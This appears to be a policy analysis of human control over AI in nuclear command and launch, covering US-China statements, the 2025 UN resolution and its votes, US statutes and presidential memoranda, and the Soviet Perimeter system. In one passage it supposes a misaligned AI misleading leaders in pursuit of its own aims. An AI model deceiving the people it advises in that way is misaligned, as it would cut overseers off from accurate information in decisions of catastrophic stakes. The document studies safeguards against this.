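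A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so the agreement as Bessent describes it would forbid a machine from launching one on its own. It would also cover conventional operations, which the Lima commitment did not, and this could reduce the nuclear danger too. If autonomous ships or drones began a battle near Taiwan, both leaders would have to make nuclear decisions in a war that neither had chosen to start. A rule that only people may start major operations would help prevent this, provided the two militaries agreed on what "major" means. A single drone firing on a patrol boat might not count as major, but it could be enough to start such a battle.

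However, Bessent's wording on the role of people is weaker than the Lima sentence. He spoke only of human involvement in decisions that the AI makes, whereas Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. He was answering questions on television and perhaps did not weigh each word. Even on a generous reading, his account covers only the launching of operations. An AI could warn of incoming missiles and recommend a response without any breach, because neither is an operation.

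Beijing's readout does not confirm Bessent's account, but it doesn't contradict it either, since a general rule of human control over AI would include military AI, and the leaders may have discussed the military side without China publicizing it. Trump was vaguer than Bessent, saying that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he also rejected global regulation of AI that day. More than a week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

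The United States and China published matching commitments in Lima in 2024. The evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is an interview with Bessent, a US cabinet member, and one sentence published by China that is compatible with his account. Until China publishes something closer to what he described, the Lima statement is the firmer of the two, even though the US president who made it has left office.

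### Whether such statements are worth having

Sullivan's explanation supports the view that the Lima statement required no concessions. Neither country gave up a weapon, a program or a plan. Neither can inspect the other's command system, and the leaders set no penalty for violating the commitment. After Shenzhen, Putin acknowledged that the three-way declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, welcomed the line about nuclear war but told Reuters, "We need much more than rhetoric."

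A promise that requires a government to give nothing up also does little to reassure a suspicious rival, as the 2021 commission had hoped it would. A government secretly building an automatic launch system would deny it as readily as one that wasn't. American planners who suspected China of automating its launches before the Lima meeting had little reason to stop suspecting it afterwards, and the same is true of Chinese planners who suspected the United States.

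China's long hesitation complicates this argument a little. If China gave up nothing by making the statement, it could have done so in 2021 or 2023 and been praised for it. Its officials may have seen a real disadvantage in making any promise about their nuclear command. Or they may have held back because the Americans wanted the statement so much that it was worth saving for a summit. Public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and if it is the second, the delay isn't evidence about China's nuclear plans.

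A better case for the statement is that it could influence debates inside each government. Xi chairs the commission that commands China's nuclear forces, so an officer who proposed an automatic launch system would now have to argue against a position that Xi has taken publicly with an American president. The officer could still succeed, but opponents would have an easy argument to use. They may need it if AI improves enough that a machine looks more reliable than a frightened person with eight minutes to decide. American officials could use the statement in the same way, although they also have a stricter national policy to cite.

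The statement may have more value as an opening for talks, if the talks last. Earlier ones did not. China dropped the nuclear arms control meetings over Taiwan, and the Geneva talks on AI ended after one round. Taiwan and chip exports still divide the two countries. But the Arms Control Association notes that American and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss American allegations of Chinese nuclear testing, and that in Shenzhen Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China takes part in arms control. This might mean that China is becoming more willing to discuss its nuclear forces, though an omission from one speech is weak evidence.

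The most useful subject for such talks would be the part of the launch chain that the Lima agreement leaves out, where software detects attacks and advises leaders. None of the talks clearly covers this part. The dialogue promised in Washington is about AI, and the one promised in Shenzhen is about nuclear risks, so officials in each could leave AI in warning systems to the other. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will also have to deal with a round of tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on January 10.

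## Other nuclear-armed states and the United Nations vote

Russia has joined neither the 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France nor the US-Chinese statement made in Lima. It has made its own statements about human control, as have India and Pakistan. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about AI in nuclear command systems, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it.

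### Russia and the word "meaningful"

In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations on military AI in general, Russia called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint", according to a machine translation quoted by the Arms Control Association. Russia also said that the person who decides to use force is responsible for that decision. In its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference, Russia said it ensures that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in the nuclear field, with strict oversight by its top military and political leaders.

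The nuclear field includes warning, planning and the launch decision, so Russia's statement nominally covers more of the launch chain than the Lima sentence does. But a decisive role may be less than control. An official who switched on an automatic launch system in a crisis could claim to have played the decisive role in whatever it did afterwards, which matters for Perimeter, Russia's last-resort system. Russia also described its current practice without promising to continue it.

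In the 2024 comment, Russia opposed using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where its supporters want to prevent a person from approving whatever the machine proposes without understanding it. Russia also objected to several similar terms, including "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and to a requirement that AI be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It argued that international law does not clearly define any of these terms.

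This worry is reasonable for a government that might have to obey such a treaty, because a rival could accuse it of breaking a standard the two sides had never agreed on. Similarly, Iran praised the General Assembly's text for underscoring the need for "meaningful human control", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), although the General Assembly's text does not contain that phrase.

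However, the terms that Russia rejects are the ones that would matter on the indirect path. An officer who passes on a false missile warning exercises human control in the plain sense, because they could have refused. Whether they had any way to notice the error matters only under a further standard, such as "meaningful" or "explainable". If negotiators drop all such terms for being vague, they keep only "human control", which is just as vague and easier to satisfy. Russia's own term, "decisive role", is also undefined.

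### India and Pakistan

India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Three months earlier, an Indian diplomat had said at the UN that humans would make decisions "to use" nuclear weapons. The newer wording is broader because it could include decisions to raise the alert level or move missiles, but it leaves out the warnings and advice that lead to such decisions.

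ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by two analysts at an Indian think tank, finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon. They cite the political leadership's firm control over nuclear weapons and the early state of India's military AI industry. They also want India to upgrade its command systems and respond more nimbly as other nuclear powers adopt AI. India's restraint may therefore be partly due to a lack of capacity, which could change.

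Pakistan, like Russia, responded to the UN's request for views on military AI. It said that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that it supported this principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Russia wants to keep that term out of agreements. Most of the states Pakistan was praising had promised "human control" without the word "meaningful", so Pakistan's version is stricter than theirs. It is also indirect, because Pakistan supports the principle without saying how it runs its own forces. Its 2024 endorsement of the Seoul blueprint is wider in scope, because the blueprint also mentions the actions that inform a decision.

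### Israel and North Korea

The Arms Control Association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea on human control. In the autumn of 2025, both countries' diplomats spoke about other nuclear resolutions in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, but neither country explained its vote on the AI resolution.

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. A promise to keep them under human control would do so, which is an obvious reason for its silence. North Korea doesn't have this problem, because its constitution declares it a nuclear-armed state. But UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records its diplomat telling the committee that no resolution there should put its right to these weapons up for discussion. A government that takes this view is unlikely to accept UN advice on how to command them.

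### What the General Assembly demanded

Mexico led the drafting of resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted on December 1, 2025. The first operative paragraph "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The second urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies that affirm this principle, put it into practice, and state that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Governments may withhold what their national security requires, and reporting to international forums is voluntary. The third calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and the fourth put the subject on the Assembly's provisional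 agenda for autumn 2026.

The resolution is not legally binding, despite the word "demands". It also does not forbid AI in nuclear command, since the first paragraph is worded on the assumption that some systems will contain it. The second paragraph's request for published policies may apply to fewer countries than the first paragraph, because "nuclear-weapon states" in the NPT means only the five recognized ones. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could therefore argue that the request does not apply to them.

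The preamble addresses the indirect path more explicitly than any of the nuclear powers' own promises do. The Assembly warns that AI could distort the setting in which leaders decide and give them less time to respond. It also lists ways an AI system might mislead them, including malfunction, intrusion, automation bias and hallucinations (false outputs presented as fact). The preamble does not mention a misaligned AI that misleads people in pursuit of its own aims, though it says its list of technical limitations is incomplete.

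Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph containing this list. It objected that malfunction and intrusion are risks of digital systems in general, and that the wording might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. The second objection is fair as long as people control the launch, but an AI error that misled a president into ordering one would be just as destructive.

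### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six nuclear-armed states voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states abstained, according to an analysis by RSIS, a think tank in Singapore.

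| State | Public position on human control | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions | Against |
| Britain | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Against |
| France | The same as Britain's | Against |
| Russia | A decisive role for human involvement and judgment | Against |
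| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| India | Human control over decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Support for meaningful human control over decisions on use | Abstained |
| Israel | None known | Against |
| North Korea | None known | Against |

Russia gave the fullest explanation. Its diplomat told the First Committee that it was counterproductive to separate the nuclear uses of AI from broader strategic stability, and that states with nuclear weapons should lead discussion of these sensitive matters. He also called the text premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. The earlier objection was to "meaningful human control", but this one also covers "human control", a phrase Russia had itself used in 2024. The third paragraph of the resolution asks states to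 work out common understandings of such terms. Russia's complaint is therefore stronger as an argument about who should do that work, and in what order, than as an argument against doing it.

India abstained because it considered AI in nuclear command a very complex subject, with concepts that countries interpret differently. It added that AI might improve nuclear command systems and that nobody should stigmatize a whole technology. RSIS reports that Pakistan objected that the resolution left out nuclear risks of AI beyond command systems and ignored differences in how states manage these systems and how much they disclose about them. RSIS also reports that China's reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear powers.

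### Why the United States, Britain and France voted no

France, Britain and the United States promised in 2022 to keep people in control of the actions that inform and execute a nuclear decision. The resolution's preamble quotes their words with approval but attributes them only to France and Britain, and credits the United States with the Lima sentence. After the committee vote, France spoke for all three and addressed the resolution in three sentences of its *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025). France said the three countries had not been able to support the text, gave as the only reason that it does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and repeated the 2022 promise.

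Critics were right that the resolution says little about the benefits of AI. One paragraph of the preamble welcomes AI as a tool for disarmament, for example in verifying that states have given up weapons. But the resolution does not acknowledge that AI could make warning systems more accurate, a hope expressed by the 2021 American commission and in the British defense strategy.

Still, several friendly governments made the same complaint and did not vote no. Australia and Switzerland voted yes, although Australia wanted more on the opportunities of AI and Switzerland thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. If the lack of balance had been the only problem, the three governments could have abstained, as Japan did, instead of voting no.

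The sponsors could not formally answer the criticism, because the committee's rules do not let them explain votes on their own proposals. Before the vote, Mexico said that it had consulted other countries since July, that the draft reflected the proposals it had received, and that the text created no new process and cost nothing. Egypt, which voted in favor, said afterwards that it regretted that the resolution had given up much of its ambition while Mexico looked for common ground, and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back".

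The United States objected more generally to UN work on AI. It warned that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, so the objection came with the Trump administration. It may well explain the American vote on the nuclear resolution, but it doesn't explain the British and French votes, because neither country opposed the companion resolution, which the Assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5.

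### Whether the wider scope explains the votes

The resolution also covers more than the nuclear powers had offered. It applies to the whole command, control and communications system, including software that filters sensor readings or routes messages, whether or not a government considers that software critical. China and India had spoken only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and even the Western promise of 2022 covered only "critical" actions.

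This difference does not seem to explain the votes, because the states with the narrowest promises did not resist most. China and India abstained, while the three countries whose promise came closest to the resolution voted against it. Pakistan complained that the text was too narrow. The Trump administration later dropped the word "critical" from its own promise, so the word's absence from the resolution was probably not why Washington objected.

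The test is rough, because governments also consider their relations with other countries when they vote. Many developing countries backed the resolution, and China and India may have abstained to avoid offending them. India's explanation fits the idea that scope mattered, since India accepted human control over the decision but hesitated over AI in the rest of the system. Scope may also have influenced the three Western governments, but they didn't mention it, and they could have named any phrase they objected to.

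A better explanation for the whole pattern is that the nuclear-armed states don't want the General Assembly to set even mild expectations for their command systems. RSIS suggests this motive, and Russia nearly stated it when it said that the discussion belonged mainly to states with nuclear weapons. A government can later reword its own promise, as the United States did, but a resolution stays on record in the Assembly's words, and other countries can cite it every year. For Britain and France this motive is still an inference, but it explains how they could reject the text and repeat their own promise in the same short passage.

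Their votes are therefore weak evidence that any of the three plans to hand launch decisions to a machine. They are more informative about AI's indirect influence on those decisions, through warning and advice. The resolution would have had the three states publish how they keep people in control of systems that use AI. Outsiders would need this information to judge whether the 2022 promise has any effect on that indirect influence.

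### The subject in 2026

Three of the five recognized nuclear powers, Russia, the United States and France, addressed human control of nuclear launch decisions in their national reports for the NPT review conference in New York in the spring of 2026. Each used its own wording, and the reports did not establish a common rule. In July, after the conference, the Arms Control Association still found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply or enforce the principle of human control. An agreement at the conference would not have covered India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined the treaty, or North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

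UN talks on autonomous weapons met similar resistance that November. Countries settled for further talks, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the agreement. The negotiations involved the same dispute over how much human control to require and whether to make the requirement binding, although they were not about nuclear command.

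On December 4, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, ended their first review conference by calling on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They also warned about the risks of building AI into nuclear command systems, according to Lederer (2026), in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, but Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that it had influenced them. She cited a new British inquiry into veterans of the country's nuclear tests and a French law that widened compensation for test victims, neither of which concerns AI or how governments command their nuclear weapons.

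## What US law says about AI and nuclear launch

The commitments described so far bind governments only politically, and a president can reword or drop the American one unilaterally, while a law is harder to undo. In December 2024 Congress passed a law on AI and nuclear weapons, but it doesn't prohibit anything, and its protections cover how a president's order is carried out far more than the information the order is based on. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a ban on using AI for the launch decision, which would have to survive negotiations with the House to become law.

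### How much force each text has

The provisions Congress passes vary in legal force. A "sense of Congress" records an opinion that officials can ignore without breaking the law. A statement of policy declares what the United States aims to do. Judges and officials may consult it when another law is unclear, but it rarely creates an enforceable duty. A funding ban forbids the government to spend money on a particular activity, and officials who knowingly violate it can face penalties. A direct prohibition makes the activity itself unlawful, however it is funded.

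Federal agencies must follow presidential orders, which can be as strict as any law, but the same president or the next one can quickly cancel them.

Apart from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main American texts on AI and nuclear launch are these:

| Text | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act (2023) | Funding ban | Never passed |
| Framework issued with the October 2024 memorandum | Prohibition by presidential order | Rescinded in June 2026 |
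| Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense act | Sense of Congress and statement of policy | In force |
| Senator Gillibrand's bill (June 2026) | Ban on AI in nuclear targeting | Introduced, but left out of the Senate committee's defense bill |
| Section 1647 of the Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill | Direct prohibition | Approved in committee |

Of these, only section 1638 is in force, and it has the least legal weight.

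### The 2023 bill

Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in 2023. Buck was a Republican and the others were Democrats. Their bill would have barred federal spending on an autonomous weapon that launches a nuclear weapon, or selects or engages targets for a nuclear launch, without "meaningful human control".

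A funding ban suits a machine that doesn't exist yet, because building one would take years of spending that Congress has to approve. The sponsors also chose the stricter term "meaningful", which Russia wants to keep out of international agreements and which the American promise of 2022 doesn't contain. The bill covered the selection of targets as well as the launch itself. But it dealt with autonomous weapons, so it probably wouldn't have covered software that reports an attack to an officer or suggests targets to a human planner.

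Neither chamber passed the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Section 1638, clause by clause

Congress legislated on AI and nuclear launch in section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. The NDAA is the yearly law that sets defense policy. Section 1638 has two short subsections, and AGORA's database of AI laws reproduces it in full in the entry *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*.

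Congress begins with its opinion that the "considered use" of AI could make strategic communications and early warning networks more secure. It also says AI could make planning more efficient, which would reduce the risk of collateral damage, and improve the modeling of how weapons work, which helps the government maintain its stockpile. Congress adds that "particular care" is necessary so that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

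These opinions have no legal effect, but they show what Congress had in mind. Two of the three uses of AI it welcomes, in warning networks and in planning, come before the president's decision. The wording on warning most naturally refers to protecting the networks from intruders and breakdowns rather than to AI that interprets sensor data, though Congress didn't discourage using AI to interpret the data either.

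The statement of policy follows. The use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and Congress names three ways in which it might:

- **The functionality of weapons systems.** An AI model might, for example, wrongly predict that a redesigned part is safe, and leave a warhead more likely to fail or to go off by accident.
- **The validation of communications from command authorities.** This is the checking of codes that lets officers and crews know an order is genuine. If the Pentagon let a program do the checking and the program accepted a false order, AI would have compromised the safeguard.
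- **The principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".** Somebody has to do something, such as turn a key, before a weapon is launched.

The word "positive" is the most useful one in the section. A person who could have stopped a launch but did nothing has not taken a positive action, so keeping a human merely on the loop would go against the policy. The sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima is less clear on this point. Congress did not specify how many people have to act, or at which steps, so the Pentagon could automate much of what missile crews do now and still follow the principle, as long as some people had to act before a launch.

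Congress also assumed that the president makes the decision. AGORA's summary describes the policy as protecting "human decision-making with respect to the use of nuclear weapons", but the law mentions human actions only in carrying out a decision. If a president handed the decision to a machine in advance, people would still have to carry out the launch. That would be a real obstacle on the direct path, even though no person would have given the order.

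The section does much less to stop AI from causing a launch indirectly, by giving a president a false warning. If the president responds by ordering a launch, the order is genuine, the codes are valid, the weapons work as designed and human crews launch them. The program has therefore compromised none of the three things that Congress listed, and the list does not include false information. One could still argue that confirming an attack with two independent kinds of sensor is itself a nuclear safeguard, and that a program that undermined it would violate the policy, but Congress's list makes that argument harder to sustain.

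In 2022, the three Western governments promised to keep people involved in both informing and executing nuclear decisions. Congress wrote only the part about executing decisions into law, and worded it as what AI "should not" do. The section contains no official duties, deadlines, reporting requirements or penalties. It also has no expiry date, so it has outlasted a stricter rule from the same autumn.

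### The October 2024 memorandum and its replacement

The White House had published that rule two months before section 1638 became law. On October 24, 2024, it released a memorandum on AI in national security, signed by Biden, and a framework for the agencies that had to apply it. The framework divided the regulated uses of AI into three groups (Liang 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). For high-impact uses, and for uses affecting federal personnel, agencies had to follow minimum safety practices or obtain a yearly waiver. The third group was prohibited uses, for which agencies could not obtain a waiver.

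One prohibition barred agencies from using AI to remove people from any step "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. It turned the promise from the 2022 posture review into an order. It was stricter than section 1638 because it was a ban, and broader because it included the steps that inform the president.

It also kept the weaknesses of the 2022 wording, including the undefined word "critical". Liang notes that another part of the framework allowed intelligence reports based solely on AI output if the reader received sufficient warning. A report on whether an adversary was preparing to attack might therefore have come entirely from a model. The warning would help a reader who saw the original, but officials could easily leave it out when summarizing the report for their superiors. The American Civil Liberties Union complained at the time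 that the framework mostly let agencies decide how to reduce the risks, without independent oversight.

On June 5, 2026, Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The framework was guidance issued under Biden's memorandum, so its list of forbidden uses almost certainly stopped applying then, after a little over nineteen months.

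The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. Trump ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters and a new policy on AI in national security systems, both due by September 3. Either document could contain a rule on nuclear launch. A rule in the classified annex could bind the agencies as firmly as the old one did, but it would not reassure the American public or foreign governments.

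The nuclear ban seems to have disappeared because it was part of a larger framework that the Trump administration wanted to replace. Nothing suggests that Trump rescinded the framework to let AI launch missiles. Only weeks earlier, his administration had reaffirmed that it would keep a human in the loop, in its report to the NPT review conference. The rescission is still a loss, because officials who want to buy a questionable system can no longer look up a public list and find that the president has forbidden it.

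The new memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The definition does not require anyone to approve an action beforehand. This standard is sensible for most software, but a nuclear missile can't be recalled, so corrective action after a mistaken launch would come too late.

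Observers have interpreted the memorandum in opposite ways. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticized it for speeding up the use of AI while giving only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) counted it among the signs that the administration was becoming more careful. Both readings have some support, since Trump ordered faster adoption and rigorous testing in the same document. However, the public rules on nuclear launch are looser than before.

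### The ban proposed in 2026

Trump signed the fiscal 2026 NDAA on December 18, 2025, after the House passed it 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The act evidently lacked the hard ban that the sponsors of the 2023 bill wanted, because lawmakers were pursuing one again six months later.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes this second attempt. Several members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced bills on military AI in the first half of 2026. On June 2, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI for targeting nuclear weapons. On June 8, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed general rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA two days later. Its Republican majority accepted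 most of the Coons-Reed text and large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, but the draft left out Gillibrand's targeting ban.

The omission matters because choosing targets is one of the steps where AI could influence a decision without making it. Gillibrand's proposal would also have conflicted with the opinion Congress expressed in 2024, in section 1638, that AI can improve planning.

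Section 1647, set out in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would bar the secretary of defense from using "autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", "except as may be provided in another statute". The bill defines autonomy to include any capability that makes an action automatic. Like the joint promise of 2022, the ban would therefore also cover an automatic trigger that uses no AI.

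Using AI "for the decision" is harder to interpret. The ban could cover advice, such as when a general asks a model whether to recommend a strike, or it could forbid only letting a machine make the decision itself. The narrower reading fits the rest of the section better, since it opens by making it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable. If the committee had wanted to keep AI out of nuclear advice, it would probably have said so more plainly, and it had Gillibrand's bill as an example of how to name a specific use.

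The ban also applies to the secretary, who does not have launch authority. This makes some sense, because the secretary runs the department that would build and operate an automatic launch system. But the section doesn't mention the president, who makes the launch decision, so a president who consulted a chatbot before ordering a strike would not violate it.

Three other passages could weaken the ban:

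- **Scope.** The section's requirements apply only to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI used in lethal targeting. The bill describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets". A system that fired missiles at targets people had chosen years earlier might not be selecting anything, and a lawyer could argue that it falls outside. Warning software that only reports what the sensors detect would be outside in any case.
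- **Emergencies.** Nothing in the section is to prevent the "rapid development and deployment" of AI-based military capabilities in a crisis, conflict or war. A government is most likely to want an automatic launch system at exactly such a time.
- **Duration.** The committee calls the section "temporary in nature until the governed technologies mature". It set no end date, but the phrase treats the nuclear ban like the testing rules around it, as a precaution against immature software. Many supporters of human control would object to a machine deciding to start a nuclear war however well it worked.

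None of these passages clearly permits an automated launch. A court or a Pentagon lawyer could reasonably conclude that a specific prohibition outweighs general language about rapid deployment. Still, putting the nuclear ban in its own section would have removed the doubt.

Some other parts of the bill might do more about the indirect path, although none is specifically about nuclear weapons. Section 1649 would have the Pentagon study whether people who work with AI, including decision support tools, lose their skills, rely on it too much or become less aware of the situation around them. Section 1650 would require vendors to make their AI systems cite sources for the text and images they produce, so an officer who received a summary could check where a claim came from. This might expose a mistake in a crisis lasting days, but there would be no time to check citations if a missile were ten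 minutes away.

The House committee's version of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot program on technologies to authenticate "human authorization for consequential actions". Proof that a person approved an order becomes more valuable as software gets better at imitating people. However, a pilot program is not a requirement, and the section's title does not mention nuclear orders.

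### Where the fiscal 2027 bill stands

The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, according to POGO (2026), a watchdog group. In the Senate, a July 14 motion to bring the committee's bill to the floor failed because it received 50 votes, with 46 against, and needed 60. In September, POGO expected that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only the committee's text. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the committee version.

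The parties don't seem to be divided over the nuclear ban. The committee passed the bill 18 to 9, with nine Democrats opposed (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Summary*, 2026). They included Gillibrand and Kelly, two of the senators who had worked on limits for military AI. Kelly had won a provision requiring "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, but voted no because of the bill's $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's conduct of the war with Iran (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). An uncontroversial clause can still disappear in the final negotiations, where a few members settle hundreds of differences. The last two of these acts became law in December.

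### Who could enforce any of this

Courts are unlikely to enforce human control over nuclear launch decisions. A person who sues the government normally has to show a concrete injury, and nobody could show an injury from a secret AI launch program before it was used. The government could also withhold evidence on security grounds. Section 1638 imposes no duty that a judge could enforce, and Trump's 2026 memorandum, like most such documents, expressly creates no rights enforceable in court.

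Congress's defense committees can question officials in secret, demand reports and withhold money, and they have already required a fail-safe review of the nuclear forces. The Senate bill would also require a yearly report on its AI rules until 2037 and a central record of failures and near misses. But the committees depend largely on the Pentagon to tell them what exists. American commanders had secret advance permission to use nuclear weapons until 1968, and the public learned about it only decades later. A president who gave similar permission to a machine would also have reason to keep it secret.

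The Senate bill would also require the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to make sure that AI systems work in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut this office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

Trump's memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's approval. There is a good reason for this, since a commander should not lose a system in battle because a supplier disagrees with the war. But a developer that discovered its model in a launch system could also do no more than object, unless the government approved switching it off.

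The people most likely to enforce a ban work inside the Pentagon. A system that could launch nuclear weapons by itself would need engineers, contracts, tests and legal reviews. A lawyer reviewing the project could cite the ban to stop it, or at least force someone senior to overrule the objection in writing. Under section 1638, the lawyer could only say that the project went against a policy. Officers must also refuse illegal orders, and a statutory ban would make it easier for them to recognize one. These checks work only while the system is being built, because once it was running, a launch could be over before anyone had checked the law.

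The Constitution limits how far a statute can bind the president. It makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them, and lawyers have long disagreed about the boundary between these powers. A law against building an automatic launch system is fairly safe constitutionally, because Congress routinely decides what equipment the military has. A law on how a president must reach a decision during an attack would be much more doubtful. Presidents sometimes sign a defense act while declaring that they will not be bound by provisions they think intrude on their powers.

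Congress already sets other limits on nuclear policy. Existing law forbids cutting the deployed ICBM force below 400 missiles or reducing its alert level, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the Senate bill would reinforce this. These limits are a useful precedent for a ban on automated launch. However, the bill that would forbid a machine to decide on a launch would also help preserve the weapons that put a president under the most time pressure, and that pressure is one of the main reasons to want a machine's help.

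### Whether a hard ban is worth having

The fate of the October 2024 framework is the best argument for a statute. The framework contained the strictest American rule on AI and nuclear launch, and a new president removed the framework without debate, even though possibly no one objected to that particular rule. Repealing a statute takes a vote of both houses, and members would have to explain publicly why they wanted to allow what every recent administration has said it would never do.

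A ban also wouldn't require the United States to stop any program, since it says it has no plan to let AI decide on nuclear use. Foreign governments could read the law. They still couldn't inspect American command systems, but a statute that Pentagon lawyers have to apply is better evidence of intent than a policy document.

Opponents can reply that a ban would change nothing today if no one intends to build such a system, and that it might limit a future president who faces an unforeseen danger, such as an enemy able to destroy the American leadership in a few minutes. This objection has some weight, but Congress could amend the law if the danger appeared, as it amends much of defense law every year. The greater risk is that a president would want the system during a crisis, when there would be little time to test it and a strong temptation to trust it.

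Drafting a ban is a more serious difficulty. A broad ban on using AI for nuclear decisions might force the Pentagon to remove software that helps analysts reject false alarms, which would make a mistaken launch more likely. A narrow ban would still allow AI to be used for warning and advice, and might persuade lawmakers that they had dealt with the problem. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe a recent conventional strike that shows how much a narrow rule can miss. During the war with Iran, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that outdated information had led Maven, a military system for identifying targets, to treat the school as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, although it had stopped being part of one by 2016. Pentagon policy already required human judgment over the use of force, but a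 rule about who makes the decision would not have corrected the faulty data Baker described.

On balance, the case for a narrow ban seems stronger, provided that Congress clarifies the ban's scope and how it applies in emergencies, and does not treat the ban as a solution to the indirect path. AI in warning and planning needs a different kind of law, one that requires testing, independent evidence and reporting to Congress, because the government has good reasons to use some of that software.

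## Automated launch, the path the commitments forbid

The Senate's proposed ban and most of the international commitments are meant to prevent machines from having the authority to launch nuclear weapons. No state is known to have built a machine that can launch them without human involvement. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, a last-resort system that Western writers often call Dead Hand. Its designers kept a few officers at the end of the process, so it is a useful test of what "human control" means.

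### How Perimeter worked

A government that wants a machine to launch its weapons has to choose the launch conditions in advance, install sensors that can detect them, and give the machine a way to send valid orders without the leader's involvement. Governments usually want this because they fear decapitation, a strike that kills the leaders before they can order retaliation.

The United States had the same fear. Blair (2014), in a review of Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents, describes declassified studies that found a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the country's leaders and destroy their means of sending orders. American presidents responded by delegating authority to senior officers. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did so in various circumstances.

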